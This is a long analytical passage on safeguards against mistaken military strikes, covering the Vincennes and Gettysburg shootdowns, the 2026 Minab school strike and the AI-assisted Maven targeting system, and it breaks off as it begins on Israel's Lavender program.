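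Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides called it 4131. When the data link between the ships matched the two tracks, the computers kept 4131 and freed 4474, which was then assigned to a distant military aircraft. Critics later suggested that someone on Vincennes asked the computer about 4474 and read out the altitude of the military aircraft, which was descending. This would explain the reports that the airliner was diving, but the inquiry did not settle on this explanation.

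Fogarty's team put more weight on stress. After one operator announced an F-14, others seem to have misread their data to fit that report, which the team called "scenario fulfillment". The displays made this easy because the large screens in front of the captain showed each contact's course and speed but not its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small separate display that didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember the previous number and compare. The captain had three minutes and forty seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was also fighting a gun battle during that time.

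The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. The Navy disciplined no one. Admiral William Crowe, who endorsed the findings as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still recommended better displays so that a captain would not have to look from one screen to another for vital data. His recommendation is hard to reconcile with the finding that the system worked. A display that lets a frightened crew believe a climbing aircraft is diving is part of the failure, even if every number on it is correct.

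Kahn and colleagues go further than the inquiry and write that Aegis identified the contact as a civilian aircraft. Aegis recorded a civilian code and a climb, but it could not recognise an airliner. The ship labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" because the aircraft had come from Iran.

A binding safeguard could have used data the ship already had. Blocking launches against any contact sending a civilian code would have saved the airliner, but Iranian fighters could send civilian codes too, and would have had good reason to. A safer rule would have made the computer compare the spoken reports with its own record and hold the launch until an officer acknowledged that the contact was climbing. That would have taken a few seconds out of nearly four minutes. It might not have changed the captain's mind, since an F-14 can also climb, but it would have corrected the most alarming false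 report. The captain of Sides had also been watching the contact and had judged that it was no threat, which could have served as another warning.

### The night of the Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024 Gettysburg was guarding the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and in charge of air defence for the strike group. It was the first ship to come out of a long and controversial modernisation, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). On the evening of 21 December the carrier's jets bombed Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with cruise missiles and drones sooner than the crew had expected.

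*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the Navy's redacted report, reconstructs the shootdown. By 23:23 GMT most of the aircraft had landed. Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks, announced an engagement about a minute later and fired. The target was an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other jets. It was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members ejected before the missile struck. About 40 seconds later Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18, five nautical miles behind the first. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile, whose motor had just burned out, passed one or two plane lengths away.

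Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew tracked a third F/A-18 as a target but did not fire at it. A helicopter was close to the ship's deck during the launches. Nobody had told the helicopter's crew about the engagement, and the flash of the first launch flooded their night-vision goggles.

### What the crew did not know about its own equipment

A returning jet can automatically show that it is friendly by answering an encrypted IFF challenge called Mode 5 and by broadcasting its identity and position over Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft share. Another network, Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), combines radar data from ships and aircraft, so that one can keep tracking what another has lost. According to Shukla, Gettysburg deployed with known problems in all three systems.

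The watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the IFF failed five times, and the crew reset it each time without reporting the failures to the strike group. A standing order required every US ship in the group to have fully working IFF, but nothing stopped a ship with faulty IFF from defending the group.

The faults also took several forms, which made them harder to notice. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe old replies that stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that did not match up with CEC. Link 16 was down from about six that evening until just after nine. It was working again two hours before the shootdown, but investigators still listed a problem with the position reports that friendly aircraft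 send over it.

As the jets returned, the operators on duty did not know that the IFF was not working, TWZ reports. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch in the combat information centre was changing, the ship had to reduce its radar coverage for the helicopter to land, and the E-2D radar aircraft overhead had a radar fault. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

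A short calculation shows why the state of the IFF mattered so much. Let *q* be the chance that a friendly aircraft's reply fails to appear on the screen. A missile never replies, so silence multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 1/*q*:

odds after silence = odds before × 1/*q*.

In an invented example where one in five contacts on such an approach is a missile, the odds of a missile before the challenge are 1 to 4.

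| Share of friendly replies that fail to appear | Odds of a missile after silence | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| 10% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 50% | 1 to 2 | 33% |

If the captain thinks a missed missile and a wrongful shot are equally bad, he should fire in the top row and hold fire in the bottom one, even though the contact and its silence are the same in both. A crew that believes its IFF is working will reason from the top row whatever the true figure is, so the operators on duty could have reasoned well and still fired.

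### A lock that opened when IFF failed

If Kevin Eyer is right, Gettysburg did have a binding safeguard. Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote about the case in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy published its findings. He writes that the ship automatically challenges a target before any missile launch, and that the missile system will not fire if the target sends a valid Mode 5 reply. This is much stronger protection than Vincennes had, because no operator has to set a window or read out a code.

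However, the lock blocks a launch only when a friendly reply arrives, so it has no effect if the reply is lost. Eyer says that the ship's command-and-decision software sometimes held up three kinds of message: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. Because all three passed through the same software, they could fail together, and counting the ship's sources of information would have overstated how well it was protected.

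By his account, one operator did get a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet earlier in its approach. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter and lost the jet, along with its friendly label. When the ship detected the jet again as a new contact, the crew labelled it an incoming missile. This 2024 error resembles the one with track 4474 in 1988, when a track number may have carried over from one aircraft to another. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but he reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck.

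Eyer relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the events, so these details are weaker evidence than the logbook. But the official findings support part of his account. Investigators listed faults in IFF and in the Link 16 position reports, and a Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships "across the board".

### Who could have stopped the second missile

The strike group used "command by negation", meaning that a subordinate acts on his own judgement unless a superior forbids it. The admiral's veto was therefore only advisory, like an operator's objection in Patriot's automatic mode.

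At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer became the first person on the carrier to notice that a supposed missile had the track of a friendly aircraft. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer in charge of the carrier's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

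The finding is fair for the group as a whole, because the carrier's approach controllers were already talking to the lead jet, but it is harsh about the second shot. A superior had about 40 seconds between the launches to notice the error, believe it and get through on a busy circuit. A veto gives little protection if it takes longer to use than the weapon takes to fire, whatever the rank of the person who holds it.

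### Training, blame and repairs

Gettysburg had hardly practised with the group it was defending. According to The Aviationist, it had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier, and a shortage of tankers had cut a joint exercise before the deployment from ten days to two. One strike group official told investigators that they had to work down a list of tasks without trying anything a different way. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strike and had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones where both ships and aircraft could engage targets.

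Investigators held the captain mainly responsible and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they also found that sailors throughout the chain of command had failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk the group had accumulated. The captain left his post in January 2025.

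The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. It also set up an office to apply lessons from accidents to training. A senior officer said the software work was still under way when the findings came out in December 2025. Until the faults are fixed, crews have to know about them and allow for them, which the crew of Gettysburg did not do.

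### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis with Patriot to show how organisations can shape automation bias. The two systems offer nearly the same settings, from identifying targets by hand to automatic fire, but the services use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, in keeping with Army training. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to each engagement, has them evaluate contacts even when the computer could, and teaches them that the equipment can fail.

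CSET argues that relying on automation and relying on human judgment lead to different mistakes. Patriot crews accepted wrong labels in 2003, while the crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct data. A policy of keeping people in control does not by itself prevent accidents, and the right balance depends on the mission.

The comparison is useful, but it rests on very few accidents. It leaves out how many contacts each system handled correctly, and the Army's mission in 2003 differed from the Navy's in 1988 in more than training. The Gettysburg case, which came a month after CSET published the study, also fits the comparison badly. The Navy supposedly distrusts machines, but the ship's crew relied on faulty ones, and the captain himself decided to fire. The case appears to combine both problems, because the person in control had little but the machine's picture to go on.

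A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, may help explain this. The manual warned that IFF might not be working and told crews to send aircraft to look at a silent contact. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Three years after Vincennes, the Navy was teaching sailors to doubt IFF in general but to treat a silent contact as hostile in an emergency, when a mistake was most likely.

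### What had changed since 1988

The main safeguards in the two cases compare as follows.

| Safeguard | When someone added it | Binding or advisory | What stress did to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude and IFF data (Vincennes) | Original design | Advisory | Crew members reported the opposite of what the system recorded |
| Launch block on a valid Mode 5 reply (Gettysburg) | Before the deployment | Binding only if the reply arrives | Faults could keep the reply from arriving |
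| Order to keep IFF working (Gettysburg) | Procedure | Advisory | The crew reset the equipment and reported nothing |
| Strike group's veto (Gettysburg) | Procedure | Advisory | No order came for almost five minutes |

By 2024, engineers had automated the checks that Vincennes' operators got wrong. The ship in that year's shootdown sent Mode 5 IFF challenges automatically, and friendly aircraft broadcast their identity over Link 16. These measures help prevent friendly fire, but they would not have protected Flight 655, because airliners carry neither system.

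The Navy had been less successful in applying the lesson about getting vital information to the captain. On Vincennes, confident but mistaken reports from the crew prevailed over correct data. On Gettysburg, by Eyer's account, at least two operators had evidence that the jet was friendly, and someone on the carrier said so over the air-defence circuit, but not forcefully enough to be heard. In both cases, what the captain believed about the contact depended on who spoke up. A design that applied the lesson of Vincennes would have shown any evidence of a friendly identity on the captain's own screen and prevented a launch until he dismissed it.

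Such a hold could probably have saved the F/A-18. When the radar lost the jet, the computer could have kept its last valid reply and flagged any new contact that appeared where the jet should have been. It could also have stopped treating a missing reply as evidence while the IFF was faulty. The software would have needed to detect its own faults, which is hard when messages get stuck without raising an alarm, but the crew had noticed the problem and reset the IFF five times that evening. Even a manual switch to mark the IFF as unreliable would have passed the warning on to whoever was on watch.

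Holding fire gives a threat time to get closer. In 30 seconds, a contact at 300 knots comes two and a half nautical miles closer, and a cruise missile at 550 knots comes more than four and a half. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the Naval War College, describes a fictional destroyer with a stricter lock. Its launchers are disabled by a key, and Aegis is set to require permission before it fires. Supersonic missiles arrive with less than five seconds' warning, and the crew is too slow. Aegis therefore needs a hold that an officer can release at once, and that applies only when there is some evidence of a friendly aircraft, as there was in plenty on the night of the shootdown.

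### What inquiries find and what they miss

Military investigators can get evidence that nobody else can, because they can order sailors to testify and check the testimony against recorded data. Several witnesses on Vincennes described a diving F-14, and their testimony would have been convincing without the tapes. People outside Gettysburg could count the ship's eleven IFF faults a day only because of its logbook.

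Inquiries are weaker on decisions made far from the ship. Eyer writes in Station HYPO that the Navy's engineering command delivered rushed software to Gettysburg without telling the crew about its faults, one of which the command had known about since 2021. If so, somebody ashore decided that those faults were acceptable, and that decision deserves as much scrutiny as the captain's. The Navy's published summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, too little challenge from the crew and a lack of cohesion in the group, but does not mention that decision, IFF or software. The 152-page report has more about the equipment, though the Navy removed many of its conclusions before publication. The 1988 inquiry also had a gap, as Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992 that Vincennes had been in Iranian waters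 when it fired.

Inquiries also usually follow a loss, so they contain little about the times when the same fault did no harm. More than 30 US warships had fought in the region, and by the Navy's account the IFF problem was not confined to Gettysburg. Other crews must have held fire on friendly aircraft that IFF failed to identify, and it would be valuable to know why. Central Command's first statement did not even mention the missile that narrowly missed the second F/A-18. Aircrew described the incident to squadron mates, and their accounts reached social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat.

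No inquiry has yet reported on the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, so much less is known about them. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) establishes only that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that Central Command declined to discuss the suspected role of a Kuwaiti fighter while the investigation continued. No official finding connects the incident to AI, although New Lines Magazine was treating it as a warning about AI within days. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, the main question may be what he saw and heard in the cockpit.

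## Press reporting on the Minab school strike of 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and an old American intelligence record still listed it as part of that base. No official inquiry has publicly explained either this mistake or the loss of the F-15Es over Kuwait two days later. Journalists have pieced together much of the story of the school strike, mostly from anonymous officials. According to their reports, the targeting databases carried a warning that the records were out of date, and commanders approved the strikes anyway.

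### The strike and the dead

Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* places the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed close by. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two missiles hit the school, which is consistent with this account if the third missed the building.

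Video and missile fragments provide evidence, independent of anonymous officials, that the missiles were American. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base that day, and munitions experts found that fragments were consistent with the same weapon. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that he relied on an early intelligence assessment that officials almost immediately dismissed.

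The number of dead is less certain, because the full counts come from Iran:

- The Minab prosecutor's final count, as Crust News reports it, is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.
- Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July.
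- Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers, in a Reuters report by Stewart and Zengerle (2026).
- Iranian health officials, whom ProPublica cites, counted more than 165 dead and nearly 100 wounded.
- Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026) gives 268 children, far more than anyone else and perhaps a slip for 168.

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed and probably the best. It includes 73 boys and 47 girls, although most reports describe a girls' school. Outside groups have checked parts of the record. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead to names on body bags and caskets. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, from Airwars, describes Airwars' register of names and ages and puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100. These checks rule out a small toll, but they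 can't establish whether it was 156 or 182.

### What the Maven Smart System does

US forces planned much of the air campaign with the Maven Smart System, whose lead contractor is the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes it as a single map that combines many streams of intelligence. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A strike can go through the system in four steps:

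1. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
2. A person confirms or corrects the label.
3. The user picks a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result there.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying that staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. By his account, Maven also proposed munitions and directions of attack in the Iran campaign. A language model, which so far has been Anthropic's Claude, answers users' questions in ordinary language and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

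With Maven's help, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it gives are for output and staffing. Supporting the claim about quality would require a count of wrong targets before and after Maven, and nobody has published one.

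Finding the base at Minab did not require AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades. Maven's measured accuracy is therefore of little relevance to this case. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures, from a 2024 report, measure the identification of objects in images, whereas the error at Minab was in a record that already had a label.

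Press reports conflict on what AI did on the day of the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. They thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It seems to attribute to Claude the number of targets that Maven helped to strike, although Claude played a smaller part within Maven. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation had found an overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery.

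The October account deserves more weight than the March one, because it describes a nearly finished investigation, while the officials in March spoke less than two weeks after the strike. But "overreliance" is vague. Analysts may have taken a target's place in Maven's ranking to mean somebody had checked it, or leaders may have assumed that faster software meant they needed fewer checkers. No official has said publicly which of these happened, or even whether the school's record passed through Maven.

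### How the school stayed in the target database

A satellite image from 2013 shows the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had also had a web presence for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

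The Pentagon's authoritative list of targets is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. The database dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of the data by hand. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the naval facility at Minab appeared to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the MIDB, so the note never reached the people building strike lists. Analysts looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. These details come from press reports that 25 senators cited, with the caveat "if accurate", in a letter to the Pentagon on 13 July, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

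The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. The problem was well known. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. A replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), was meant to automate much of the updating but was years behind schedule when the war began. Central Command's officers therefore took the school's coordinates from the old data.

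The imagery used was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. If that is right, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, and already showed the change, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Albergotti's sources say that without an earlier image for comparison, a reviewer would have little reason to doubt a military label on a walled building next to a base. The classification was older than the imagery, and nobody had checked whether it was still correct.

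Target vetting, which the manual *JP 3-60* leaves to the commander, could have raised that question. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. According to Just Security, the same manual requires current data and forbids officers to accept an inherited database label without validating it. This is compatible with vetting being optional, because validation is a separate step. Validation is compulsory, but vetting, the check most likely to expose an old record, takes place only if a commander asks for it. Legal review would not have caught the mistake, because the lawyer works from the same record.

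### The warnings

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had known the data was old. According to Reed's (2026) summary of the report, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, three sources said commanders had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years out of date and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists.

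*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives more of CNN's account. Both the MIDB and MARS showed that staff had to update the Iranian records before using them. Shortly before the war and for weeks after it began, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts had thousands of records to update and began with missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and were the most immediate threat to US forces. They left fixed sites until last and had not reached many of them by 28 February.

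The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the alerts as embedded in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If so, the safeguard was built in but advisory. The alert was correct, was attached to the right data and reached the people it was meant for, but the strike went ahead because the system allowed them to proceed despite it. The launch lock on USS Gettysburg, by contrast, failed because the friendly reply could get lost on the way.

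The number of flagged records helps explain why experienced officers might do that. In a hypothetical list of 2,000 flagged records, ten are badly wrong. An officer who opens 100 at random has about a 60% chance of finding none of the ten, and could then reasonably conclude that the flag means little. If he approves the rest, all ten wrong targets will stay on the strike list. A commander can infer from a warning on most records that the whole list is risky, but he can't use it to find the school.

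Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), another summary of CNN's report, states that a target could enter a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. That requirement was formally binding. If the system required the same approval for old records as for new ones, its warnings about old records were purely advisory. If commanders had to waive each warning separately, a binding safeguard existed and they overrode it. The second case would count more heavily against the view that binding safeguards solve the problem, but the public accounts don't establish which case occurred.

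### How much rests on unnamed officials

Dozens of articles repeat these claims, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Reed, Harici, The New Arab and Xinhua all draw on the same CNN report and the same three people. In September, the Iranian state outlet Press TV published *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). Khaama Press's article on the investigation, which credits Bloomberg, appeared the same day.

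| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Video, missile fragments and satellite images |
| The school was visibly separate from the base by 2016 | Satellite images that outsiders can examine |
| The target data still listed it as military | Unnamed officials who spoke to several news organisations |
| An analyst noticed the school in 2019 | Unnamed people describing what investigators found |
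| Commanders went past warnings for "expediency" | Two unnamed sources in one CNN report |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Unnamed people describing an unpublished report to Bloomberg |

The evidence for the upper rows is much stronger than for the lower ones. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, all anonymously. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed to the Post the New York Times's report of outdated data, which makes it hard to doubt that the data was old. Trump told Fox News that it was "possible" old intelligence had led to the strike, although he also suggested, without evidence, that pictures of the missile fragments might be AI-generated.

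The claim about expediency needs more caution. People who maintain databases have a reason to blame commanders for ignoring the data, and commanders have a reason to blame the databases or the software. CNN's sources may be truthful but have seen only part of the decision. After the Vincennes shootdown, investigators could check what honest witnesses remembered against the ship's tapes. The equivalent for Minab would be a log showing who opened the record, what the screen displayed and who approved the target, but none of that information is public.

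### Who or what was to blame

Suspicion fell first on AI. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reported that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon what part AI had played in choosing targets. Just Security offers a plausible mechanism. If Maven or a similar tool imported old labels without checking them, it would not have created the error, but it "may have laundered it" by making an old guess look like a fresh analysis. An officer looking at a map can't easily tell a building checked yesterday from one not checked since 2013. The reported finding of overreliance is consistent with this mechanism and with others.

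Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, instead blamed intelligence work done by people. By his account, the people who compile target lists missed the changes or failed to record them, and AI would probably have avoided the mistake because a web search or a closer look at the imagery would have revealed the school. The account of human error is well supported, but the claim about AI is speculation. Software could have compared old and new images of the site, and the military already had computer vision that could do this, but reviewers normally had to notice an anomaly before asking for it. Albergotti was also writing in March, months before the reports of bypassed warnings and overreliance on AI.

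Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven and then the Pentagon's joint AI centre, holds the command responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. As a founder of Maven, Shanahan has some interest in finding the fault elsewhere, but he also warned Albergotti that people could rely too heavily on the output of the kind of system he helped create and skip "critical human review".

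In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) criticizes the decision process as a whole and thinks it matters little whether AI was involved. She argues that putting a person in the loop does not fix the process, because people defer to machines and misread screens. She points out that the Pentagon adopted a civilian-harm plan in 2022 and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but scrapped the policies and cut the posts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. One study behind that work covered more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. The Intercept (2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

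Crootof's explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the others. The military could strike about ten times as many targets in a day as before, while one of the teams that might have slowed it down lost 90% of its staff. If that team had reviewed the same share of targets as before, each person would have had about 100 times as much work. The old data made the error possible, and the pressure for speed explains why nobody corrected it in time. A commander still had to approve the list, so the faults in the process do not excuse the people who ran it.

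That approval is central to Palantir's position. Albergotti reports that neither the company nor the military has shown any desire to take humans out of the "kill chain", the sequence that leads to a strike. On this view, the supplier provides a tool, and the officer who approves a wrong target is responsible for it. Neither Albergotti nor CSIS quotes the company on what its software did at Minab. The position is reasonable as to legal authority, but a supplier also helps decide how prominently a screen displays the age of a record and how many clicks it takes to ignore it. The supplier has little financial reason to get this right because, as Crootof notes, US military contractors are protected from liability for defective products.

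### What a rule on the age of data would have stopped

A binding rule would have kept a building off the strike list until someone had recently confirmed its use. The school's record was more than ten years old, so even a five-year limit on the age of records would have blocked its listing. A fresh check would very probably have found the school, since satellite images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard.

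But the rule would have had to use the right date. A lock that checked only for a recent review might have allowed the school as a target, because analysts reviewed the site several times after 2019 without correcting the database. Checking for recent imagery would also have failed once somebody attached a new picture to the old label. The safer version would require a named analyst to look at a current image and state what the building is used for now.

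Its cost depends on how many records are old and how long each check takes:

delay in days = (old records × hours per check) ÷ (analysts × hours worked per day).

The real numbers are not public, so this example assumes a team of 50 analysts, each working ten hours a day. The delays would be as follows.

| Old records | Half an hour per check | Four hours per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 day | 8 days |
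| 3,000 | 3 days | 24 days |

Analysts could also combine the two, spending half an hour on each of the 3,000 records and another four hours on the one in ten that seems doubtful, which would take a little over five days. Software could do some of the first pass. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could pick out anomalies for people to examine. According to Albergotti, even a simple internet search could have revealed this school.

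Five days is a long time once a war has started, but the senators note in their letter that the administration spent weeks planning this one. If the rule had been in force from the beginning, analysts would have had a reason to start checking the fixed sites earlier. Commanders could also have left unchecked sites out of the opening strikes, since a planned strike on a building can usually wait.

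Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has given the best reason to doubt that this applied at Minab. Stewart and Zengerle report that he told a congressional committee in May that the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. Such missiles can be fired at ships or driven away, so waiting a week could have led to American deaths. But commanders could have had this base checked first, within hours, without waiting for the whole list. A rule applied to each building would also have let them strike the parts of the base that passed while holding off on the school.

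Commanders who ignored a warning to save time would probably have overridden a lock for the same reason, and if one click could release the whole list, the lock would effectively have been another warning. Requiring a separate override for each building would make this harder. At a minute each, 2,000 overrides would take one officer about 33 hours, so he would have to decide which unchecked buildings were worth the risk, with his name on each override. Some analysts would also renew dates without checking properly. But if people had applied the rule honestly, it would very probably have saved the school on 28 February.

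### What happened afterwards

After a notable strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. Analysts finished both for Minab within a week, and their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

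A US official told CNN that the Pentagon meant its independent investigation to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at once. One of Cohen's sources disagreed, and attributed the omission to embarrassment over the agency's 2025 third-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. That assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that the sites were "obliterated", and the agency's director later lost his job. This is one person's view of other people's motives. The practical harm is clearer, because Central Command let only a handful of officers see the results of interviews with service members who had taken part in the strike, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

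Hegseth had announced the investigation on 13 March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report, saying that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In May, Cooper told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used in the war. The Intercept calls the idea of a single incident a fiction, and an official it quotes expects hundreds of cases from Iran. If that official is right, Minab is the best-known of the campaign's mistakes, and nobody can yet calculate an error rate for AI-assisted targeting.

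Congress has repeatedly asked for answers. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that early in the war Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, admitted he did not know whether a person approved every strike and said he was not looking for that much detail. The Senate applied more pressure in June, when its draft defence bill proposed restricting three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). The 25 senators who wrote in July wanted the full report, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all by 20 July.

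Crust News reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged the neglect of the target database to be worse than "mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the findings. Just Security had thought a war-crimes case unlikely, because such cases normally require proof of intent. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. It also doubted that commanders could be held responsible under international law without evidence that somebody had specifically warned them about the misclassification. CNN's account provides only part of that evidence, because the warnings it describes were about the age of the data and did not mention a school.

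Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published it.

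## Testimony and casualty records from Gaza, Somalia and Syria

Reporters investigating the Minab strike could focus on one building and one morning. Claims about AI in Gaza and Somalia cover hundreds or thousands of strikes, and they rest mainly on anonymous soldiers' accounts of their work and outside researchers' casualty counts. The soldiers mostly don't know what happened to a particular family, and the researchers mostly can't tell which software, if any, led to a particular strike.

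### What Lavender and the Gospel do

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have reportedly used at least two programs to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel marks buildings that the army says militants use, and does so "almost automatically", according to a report cited by The Conversation. Lavender marks people, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call. The reporters interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

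By their account, the process ran like this:

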